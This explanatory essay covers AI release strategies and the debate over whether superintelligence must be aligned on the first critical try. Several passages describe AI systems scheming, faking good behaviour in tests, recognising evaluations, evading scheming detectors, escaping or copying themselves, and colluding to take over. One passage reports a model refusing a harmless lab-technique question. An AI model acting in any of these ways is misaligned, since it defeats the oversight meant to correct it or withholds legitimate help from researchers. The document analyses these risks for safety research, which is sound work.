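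Filtering seems to work less well against hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot then published weights that were far better at hacking than any it had published before.

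A likely reason is that a model that writes software well has already learned much of what it needs to break software, and Moonshot wanted a model that could rival the best American ones at coding. If hacking and coding are largely the same skill, no filter can remove the hacking and leave the coding. The 81% score also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it. A user might raise the score by fine-tuning a copy, and testing the original model cannot show by how much.

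### Opening access by stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can start with a few testers, then offer the model to the public from its own servers, and publish the weights last or not at all. It can reverse every step except publishing the weights.

In the earlier calculation, suppose instead that the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after the first period, by which time a flaw would have caused a loss of 20 instead of 200. Releasing at once is then worth (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × (10 − 20)), or 17, compared with 9 for waiting. Hosting is especially useful for flaws that appear only when people use the model, because the developer can learn from that use and still withdraw the model. The advantage depends entirely on the loss staying small until somebody notices the flaw.

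Even a short testing period before release can reveal a flaw while the developer can still fix it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With the external filters switched off, an early variant had rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of these requests, well before the public launch on 17 November. Variants with all their filters on had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have given users of the hosted model some protection from the flaw. If the model's weights had been published, users could have removed the filters, and the flaw would have been permanent.

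Hosted models also keep changing after launch. SecureBio regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. A safeguard that is so strict it blocks harmless requests is also faulty, and the developer can correct it on a hosted model.

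Access can also vary by person. SecureBio puts some risky topics in a middle group that it thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about but the general public should not. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that gathers dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model, which the developer can then remove. One round of training therefore yields a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models, in which a filtered model can search a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

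A developer learns different things from each stage of a release, depending on who takes part. Invited testers are few, and they report what they find. A public launch on the developer's servers brings in a far wider range of attackers, but serious attackers may save their best methods for a copy of the model that nobody monitors. If one stage passes without incident, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will.

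### Anthropic's delay and pause

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new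 frontier model before using it to help build better ones.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay applies to one training run while Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study the 14-day wait and found a similar limit, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute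 Reallocation*, estimate that limiting the computing power used to make models more capable would have a larger effect.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
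| 60-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid AI-driven progress arrives a year later | Larsen and Dean |

These forecasts come from simplified models of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The large gap between six weeks and two or three days is more believable, because it follows from continued research.

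The six-week delay could still be useful, because Anthropic meant to spend it improving the security around its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Stealing a model's weights is as permanent as publishing them, and nobody can steal a model that does not yet exist, so better security before training starts is worth having even if the world gains only a few days. By the economists' reasoning, the delay should be judged by what Anthropic learns and fixes in that time, and by whether it would extend the delay in January if the results were bad.

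Critics doubt that it is enough. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

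Anthropic may learn more from the pause on releases than from the delay in training, because it can keep testing a model that already exists. It can also end the pause at any time. But a single company cannot pause its rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to do so.

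### What withholding costs

Holding a model back also causes losses that nobody can recover. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when a fishing fleet owner buys boats that have no other use. In the two-period example, the developer that waits never gets back the first period's earnings. If the model earned 20 in each period instead of 10, publishing at once would be worth 20 and waiting 18, so publishing would be better despite the same 10% chance of the same flaw. The earnings could represent medical research instead of money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the benefits to medicine and science as a reason for building AI at all, and the deaths of patients during an unnecessary delay would also be permanent losses.

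Openness also helps people find out whether safeguards work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and code so that others could study them. Maiwald and colleagues could train their own versions of a widely used protein model because its developers had documented how they built it. Outsiders can't run such experiments on a hosted model without the developer's permission, and the developer decides what they see. O'Brien and colleagues also credit open models with spreading power more widely. If only a few companies controlled the best models, they might be hard to dislodge later.

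Defenders need capable models too, and safeguards on hosted models sometimes block their work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory technique for analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models answered, and an expert colleague gave two of them 85% and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. The test used only one question, which the same colleague wrote and marked, but the researcher reports that many biologists meet such refusals. A hospital or small software company that runs an open model also keeps its access if another firm suspends a service.

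The case for releasing a model openly is strongest when a model of similar ability is already public, because another one adds little to what attackers can do. Open models now catch up with closed ones sooner than they used to. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that leading open models were about four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AI agents may shorten the delay for specialised tools. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a withheld tool from what its makers have published. If agents can do this, managed access protects little.

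So withholding the weights usually gains months, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. Defenders can use a hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get a copy they can alter, and the developer can watch how people try to misuse it. The developer can still publish the weights afterwards. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. Many organisations take longer than that to install a patch.

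## The argument that superintelligent AI must be aligned on the first try

People can learn from a harmful release and do better with the next model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a failure with superintelligent AI would leave nobody to learn from it. A superintelligent system would far exceed any human at almost every mental task. Aligning it means giving it motives that lead it to act as people intend, or at least not to turn against them. In this case, the system itself is the adversary and its alignment is the safeguard.

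Yudkowsky asks for very little by way of alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he writes that he would settle for a powerful system with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks current methods cannot deliver even that on the first attempt that counts. His argument has four premises:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to disempower humanity if they try.
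2. If alignment fails at that point, there will be no second attempt.
3. That situation will differ in important ways from every earlier one.
4. What people have learned by then will not be enough.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability of one AI system, or several together, to disempower humanity. The first critical try is the first occasion when humanity could not recover from an alignment failure. If all four premises hold, people will probably fail to align AI on that try.

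Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defines "first" and "critical" separately in a comment on Yudkowsky's later essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the degree that it differs from earlier tries in ways that matter. Launching astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is critical but hardly a first try. Someone can therefore accept that a critical try is coming and still expect people to succeed, as several of Yudkowsky's best-known critics do.

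### From *AGI Ruin* to *Irretrievability*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists many reasons to expect disaster and attributes most of the danger to having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks alignment is possible, and expects that people would find working methods within a century if they could go back four years after each catastrophe and try again.

His example comes from machine learning. For decades most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid, which passed training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works far better. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple solutions, and thinks that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he expects people to enter the critical try with inferior methods, as neural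 network researchers once did with the sigmoid.

Yudkowsky also argues that people will be short of time. He guessed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, so caution by the leader would only delay the danger. He thinks that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a grave threat by historical standards, and that people face both the deadline and the single try.

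The list also gives reasons to doubt that earlier work will carry over. Developers cannot train a system by letting it kill its operators and then correcting it. They have to train it while its failures are survivable, and hope that the training still holds when a failure could be fatal. Some problems may appear only once a system is dangerous, and others may return after a developer has patched them. One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this deception emerges at a typical point, about half of all alignment problems will first appear after it. Developers could try to provoke the later problems in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

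*Irretrievability* makes few new claims about AI. Yudkowsky wrote it because he thought people in AI safety kept mistaking the idea of a first critical try for the claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand. He explains the idea of a first critical try using three failures from outside AI.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected something to go wrong after launch and had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have corrected the mistake, and the engineers never regained contact.

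Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up without making it weigh any less. The lander was always out of reach, and the link made up for this only while it worked. An AI developer's ability to retrain a model or switch it off has the same limitation. If a model took control of the computers it runs on, or copied itself elsewhere, the developer would lose that ability when it was most needed.

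Viking 1 shows that a repair can destroy the means of making further repairs, but we can't infer from one accident how often this happens. NASA also operated the lander for six years without physical access to it. A misaligned AI system would be worse than the lander in one respect, because it might have a reason to break the link with its operators on purpose.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes, and could test hardware in vacuum chambers. But no ground test could fully reproduce the stresses of a launch followed by eleven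 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

Yudkowsky takes this loss to show that a small difference between test and use can make a machine fail even when its engineers are careful and understand it. Researchers understand how a large AI model works inside much less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. He also thinks the step from a safe model to a superintelligent one is far larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. The loss is good evidence that real conditions can differ from test conditions in ways nobody has thought of. It is weaker evidence that people would fail the critical try, because other probes with the same disadvantages, including Viking 1, reached Mars.

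France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. It left a gap at the wooded Ardennes because the high command thought a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, protected by their own aircraft, and France fell. France had experience from the First World War, had prepared in many ways, and was invaded gradually, but it still did not get a second attempt.

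Commenters on the essay corrected some of its history. One of them, citing the historian Bret Devereaux, explains that France built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army hoped to win a single decisive battle. The Line did roughly what its builders wanted, but the army lost the battle. The French plan as a whole was still flawed. Yudkowsky mentions war games that had pointed to an attack through the Ardennes, which French commanders ignored.

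Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised the more serious objection that Germany also had only one try, and it succeeded. When two evenly matched sides fight a contest that neither can repeat, each has about an even chance of winning. The fall of France therefore illustrates the danger of facing a capable opponent more than that of having a single attempt. Byrnes largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, but he bases it on the difficulty of the task and the gap between safe tests and the real situation.

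Yudkowsky chose all three cases because they were failures, so they cannot show how often first attempts fail. Cubesats, which are very small satellites, give a rough idea. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on the essay, writes that until about 2009 around half of them never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%. The engineer thinks this is mostly because companies launched many copies of one design and universities bought parts that had already flown, which suggests that experience helped most when it closely resembled the new task.

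*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes a broader complaint from the AI company Mechanize that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue by extended metaphor, without clear premises or a theory that data could refute. But the premises can be stated clearly enough, and critics differ on which ones they reject.

### Whether AI systems will be able to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems must ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

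| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | One AI agent could take over without help from any other | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| **Coordination** | A group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | Harder, because people may need AI agents to restrain one another |
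| **Short-term correlation** | Humanity would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without working together | Harder still, because keeping the agents from communicating would not be enough |
| **Long-term correlation** | The same could happen over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system can take over. But the obvious way to restrain a very capable agent is to use other capable agents. A company might need one superintelligent system to defend its network against another, and a third to supervise the assistant its staff rely on. The more power these systems hold collectively, the more they could do by working together. Simpler tools, defences that humans can check, and limits on communication between agents might help, but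 Carlsmith expects that some group of agents will eventually be able to take over together if development continues without slowing.

Agents could also overwhelm people without coordinating. Suppose one escapes from a company and spreads across servers in one country, and another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second begins six months later, but they may lose control of both agents if the escapes are a few days apart. A war, a natural disaster, or seeing another agent try could give many agents a reason to seek power at the same time.

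Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would restrain one another for humanity's benefit. If nobody knows how to align any of them, he expects them to strike a bargain that suits them all and leaves people out. If the arrangement fails, he adds, everyone dies and nobody can try another. But this argument works only if the arrangement fails all at once. If agents fail separately and far enough apart, people can recover from each failure, which is why Carlsmith's distinctions matter.

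It is also unclear which occasion would be the first critical try, and Carlsmith warns that people may not recognise it when it comes. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested three candidates: the moment when AI systems could first take over if they all conspired, the whole process of handing safety research to them, or the superintelligence they eventually build. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem lies in the handover.

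### What follows from having no second attempt

Carlsmith accepts that a decisive strategic advantage would bring a first critical try, but he does not find that alarming in itself, because any action is a critical try with respect to some assumption. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water assumes that it does not contain a deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. People drink anyway because the chance of poison is tiny. How worried people should be about a critical try depends on how likely it is to fail, and the lack of a second attempt does not determine that likelihood.

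Success may come from luck rather than skill. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether a new system is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. If ordinary training never produces schemers, the developer will survive without having solved the problem. Using the system would still be reckless, because the developer could not have known it wasn't scheming. Some alignment failures would also leave people in control. For example, a model that only cheats on its tasks does damage, but its developer can still correct it.

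One commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether "one shot" adds anything to the word "extinction", since nobody recovers from any extinction. Another replied by comparing two defences against an asteroid. If people can send a deflection mission, watch it fail and send another, they face a deadline, but no single mission is critical. If their only defence is a shield near Earth that they cannot test until the asteroid arrives, the shield is a critical try. In Yudkowsky's argument, superintelligence is more like the shield, because a bad enough failure would itself prevent another attempt.

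A misaligned system might also fail at its first attempt to take over, which would give people a warning if they noticed it. If nobody noticed, the system could try again, whereas people could not try again after losing control.

The chance of success also depends on the number of critical tries. Kokotajlo expects several, because each generation of AI systems will help build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. If the only difficulties were a single critical first try and people's usual overoptimism about their own projects, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. With two such tries, assuming they are independent, the chance falls to (2/3)², or about 44%.

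People should get better with practice, but they may not improve fast enough. If try number *n* fails with probability *p*ₙ, and the tries are independent, the chance of passing the first *N* of them is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*_N)

Suppose the risk of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of passing the first ten tries is then 1/11, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of passing every try stays above 1/2, however many there are. So humanity keeps a real chance only if the risk shrinks quickly or the critical tries end. Kokotajlo expects them to end once AI systems find an alignment method that works for all their successors.

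### How new the critical situation will be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that alignment won't have to survive one drastic jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training their systems as they gradually improve. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* illustrates this with OpenAI's models. The methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers have methods that carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to the next model.

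A reply in the same discussion is that this works only if the system makes no drastic move before developers update their defences. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about France, where the German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but too fast for anyone to rebuild the Maginot Line in between. Small steps help only if each one reveals something about the next and leaves time to act on it. Byrnes gives an example where they would reveal nothing: if people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, safely testing a bomb one-tenth the size would not show that the larger one was safe.

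Yudkowsky expects a break in the sequence mainly because the AI system's own options change. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI system has little reason to attempt a takeover until it could succeed. The comparison holds if the system already wants something that people would deny it. If it does not, its behavior when little is at stake may be a fair guide to its behavior when the stakes are high. Both kinds of system can behave identically in early tests.

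Kokotajlo lists further differences, some of which don't depend on the AI having a hidden motive. Developers often change several parts of a model's design and training at once. A system in charge of a company's research would encounter many more ideas and arguments than it had in testing, and these might change its goals. He also thinks AI systems will be able to recognise tests, and compares them to an imaginary spacecraft whose software contains a variable that reads 1 in every test and 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other computations, and nobody can read the code. Engineers can normally put a dummy in an astronaut's seat because the rocket behaves the same way with either aboard.

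### Learning from failures that people survive

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expects them to learn a great deal before it. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and set standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings. They can study deception in the same way. He says that people die if researchers fail to solve deception, but that solving it lets them study the problems it would have hidden. So some problems will appear late, but that alone does not make success much less likely.

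He also doubts that early systems would hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to strike. Developers keep rewarding impressive work, so training would select against systems that held back. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research.

Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and that ordinary commercial failures will therefore not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. The Chernobyl reactor may illustrate the difference. Yudkowsky cites it as a design that almost worked, but one commenter reports that at least two people had calculated in classified documents how it could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied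 on written rules instead, although the control system did not display a value that operators needed in order to follow them. If that account is right, people knew enough to prevent the disaster but did not act on it.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try downplayed the value of trial and error on less dangerous systems. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, he restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can substantially change that chance by preparing with weaker systems. They can use the weaker systems for alignment research, strengthen the world's defences, and get as much useful safety work as possible out of the AI systems. In his view, how much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker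 systems resemble the stronger ones.

Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. They do this by practising in similar enough conditions where less is at stake. Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself two months before Apollo 11. Preparation can therefore be enough for a first try, at least in engineering. But the Moon landing was an unusually favourable case, because engineers knew the physics well and it was the same in rehearsals as in the landing.

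Yudkowsky accuses his opponents of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. A company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. France could lose many skirmishes without losing the war, but it had only one chance to win the war. In the same way, developers might survive thousands of failures with weaker systems and have no second attempt at superintelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that small recoverable failures make the large one recoverable, but it does not answer Christiano, who thinks that people may learn enough from the small failures to avoid the large one.

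Yudkowsky also denies ever saying that people should work everything out from pure theory. He argues that good engineers refuse tasks they do not understand. In his example, an aerospace engineer who can send a probe to Mars would not agree to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, because science has no good theory of what a finished one would look like, and careful procedure cannot make up for the missing theory. Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is currently further out of reach than the virus, because scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

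### The dispute over whether critics had misread Yudkowsky

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to *Irretrievability* by collecting earlier statements from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. Habryka thought all four had to some degree misrepresented Yudkowsky's argument, though he was less sure about Shlegeris. Christiano, for instance, had accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing before it. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn enough beforehand. If Alice asks whether a couple will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, it makes no sense for Bob to complain that she is downplaying how selling paintings pays the rent.

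The wording of *AGI Ruin* supports this answer. Yudkowsky wrote there that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he was so gloomy about how much it would help that a reader could easily think he considered it nearly worthless. Another commenter compared the four statements with the 2022 text and judged that Christiano had mildly exaggerated it, Marks had summarised it accurately, and Carlsmith and Shlegeris had not claimed to summarise it.

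Yudkowsky suggests that his opponents misinterpret the idea because understanding it would devastate their position, but the exchange gives little support to that explanation. Greenblatt thought the quoted critics accepted that there would be a first critical try but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much earlier lessons would transfer. He called this a quantitative question and said the essay had no argument that could settle it. Marks agreed and said the clarified argument had not changed his mind.

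### How much has to carry over

Two people can agree that early experiments are extremely valuable and still expect opposite outcomes. Suppose aligning a superintelligence depends on solving ten independent problems, and earlier work has the same chance of solving each one. The outcome then depends on that chance and on whether people can survive if one problem remains unsolved.

| Chance that earlier work solves each problem | Chance of success if all ten must be solved | Chance of success if people can survive one unsolved problem |
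|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |

Raising the chance of solving each problem from 50% to 90% makes complete success more than 300 times as likely, so the experiments behind that improvement would be very valuable. But if every problem had to be solved, people would still fail about two times in three. Real alignment problems would not be independent, and one good method might solve several, which would make complete success more likely than these figures suggest.

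One commenter on *Irretrievability* described the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Shlegeris in similar terms. Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference between earlier systems and the critical one would probably be fatal. Shlegeris seems either to expect fewer such differences or to think people could survive more of them.

Estimates of the overall danger also vary widely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats an AI takeover as plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that the chance is above 98%. Kokotajlo gives an 80% or 90% chance that AI companies will lose control if they keep racing each other with their current plans. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. These figures rest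 on different assumptions about what people will do, so only part of the gap comes from disagreement about the science.

Kokotajlo also thinks people could make the first critical try less of a first by running realistic tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, or make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky writes that it would count as a victory to have AI systems that could stabilise the world and were smart enough to notice if they could not align their successors, so he does not require people to solve alignment for every future system.

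## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over

Most critics of the first-try argument expect people to learn enough from weaker AI systems to align stronger ones. When the model itself may be the adversary, the obvious way to learn is to give it chances to misbehave and watch what it does. This test is safe only if the model could not do great harm even if it misbehaved, but the situation that matters is one in which it could. A safe test therefore always differs from dangerous use in at least one way, and a model with harmful goals would benefit from detecting that difference.

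Yudkowsky's example of lending someone ten dollars before trusting them with a billion shows how much a low-stakes test can achieve. Suppose that 80 of 100 borrowers would never steal, 15 would steal any sum, and 5 would steal only a fortune. Without a test, 20% would steal the billion. A ten-dollar loan exposes the 15 who would steal any sum. Of the 85 who repay it, 5 would still steal the billion, or about 6%. The small loan removes most of the risk, but a thousand more would leave it at 6%, because all 85 would repay those too.

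An AI system could behave well in low-stakes tests and misbehave only when it has much more to gain. Detecting such a system requires a test that it would fail. Researchers are trying to make systems believe that the stakes are high, and to find ways to read their intentions directly. Such systems may be very rare, in which case low-stakes tests are enough, but low-stakes tests can't show how rare they are.

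### Safe and dangerous situations

In an essay on giving AI systems safe motives, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a model in safe situations, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous ones, where turning against people is a real option. He doesn't think this is always hard. For example, he is confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. A model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

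Several things make the problem harder with AI. Developers may be unable to judge a model's more complicated work even in a safe test, and may unknowingly reward it for lying. They can't stage some situations, such as a world in which somebody has already cured cancer. They understand little of what happens inside the model, and the model may be trying to mislead them, a problem few other scientists face. Safe situations also become scarcer as models improve, because a model that is very good at hacking or persuasion has dangerous options in almost any situation.

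Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* also describes philosophers in a Greek city who choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy's abilities will change as his mind matures, and as dictator he will have opportunities that no child has. He also knows that the philosophers are watching, which affects the behavior they see. An AI model may likewise differ between a safe test and dangerous use in its capability, its opportunities and its beliefs about its situation.

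Carlsmith advises developers not to increase a model's capability and its opportunities to cause harm at the same time. Giving a kind and honest person the chance to rob you is riskier if they have just taken an untested intelligence drug. Developers should improve a model while it has no dangerous options, test it again, and only then give it more power. The model will still face options it didn't have during testing, but at least it will be the same model that was tested. This advice gets harder to follow as models improve, because a more capable model may find dangerous options that nobody meant to give it, leaving fewer situations in which it can be tested safely.

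A model's belief about its situation can also be wrong, in either direction.

| | The model believes it is in a test | The model believes the situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| **It is in a test** | It may behave well for show, or carelessly because nothing seems to be at stake | Testers learn most from this case |
| **The situation is real** | It may do real damage while treating everything as an exercise | It acts knowing that its actions have consequences |

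### Narrowing the gap

Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. Developers first get the model to follow instructions reliably wherever they can safely check. They then make sure it isn't faking this behaviour. Next they rule out other reasons its behaviour might change, such as being corrupted by power or reaching strange conclusions when it thinks about new questions. Finally, they write instructions that forbid it to turn against people. He expects this last step to be the easiest, because sabotage and escape would violate almost any reasonable instructions.

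Carlsmith worries most about models faking good behaviour, since a capable schemer would act just like a well-meaning model. One way to catch a schemer is a "fake rogue option", in which developers make a model believe it has a real chance to seize power and see whether it tries. If this always worked, it would remove much of the gap between safe tests and dangerous use. But a model cleverer than its testers might realise it is being tested, and some situations are harder to fake than to recognise as fakes. Developers might eventually be able to change a model's beliefs through its internals instead of staging an elaborate scenario. Carlsmith does not think people can count on either method.

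Detecting that a model is scheming doesn't stop it from scheming. If developers train the model until their detector no longer flags it, they may only have taught it to evade the detector. He thinks it is much safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model. Even then, developers who discard every model that fails the check and keep trying until one passes may end up with a model that hides its scheming well.

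If the model isn't faking, developers can learn a lot from testing it in harmless new situations. Carlsmith imagines training a model not to press a button that would give it more computing power, then checking whether it still refrains when it first talks to fans of an unfamiliar football team. A model that has passed with fans of several new teams will probably pass with the next, because one group of fans is much like another. But the model's first real chance to take power may not resemble anything in the tests, and Carlsmith accepts that some of this risk may always remain.

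He also thinks people often imagine a larger leap than developers need to make, in which a modest system's alignment has to survive as the system improves itself into a superintelligence. If the system escapes its developers to do this, the escape is already the failure. Developers have to make the modest system refuse to escape, and if they succeed, the unsupervised superintelligence never exists. Developers who deliberately use each generation of AI to build the next still face a series of smaller leaps.

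### How well models recognise tests

A fake opportunity is useful only if the model believes it is real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published the first large benchmark of this ability, in which nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts and twelve models. Both studies scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

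The best model in the 2025 study scored 0.83. In the newer study, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The two studies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the transcripts differed and Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. They also found that every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, an effect large enough to change the models' ranking.

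These scores measure how well a model can work out whether it is being tested when somebody asks. A model might never consider the question on its own, and a dishonest one could give the wrong answer on purpose. Developers usually count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. That rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But a model can also notice a test and write nothing about it, which this count would miss.

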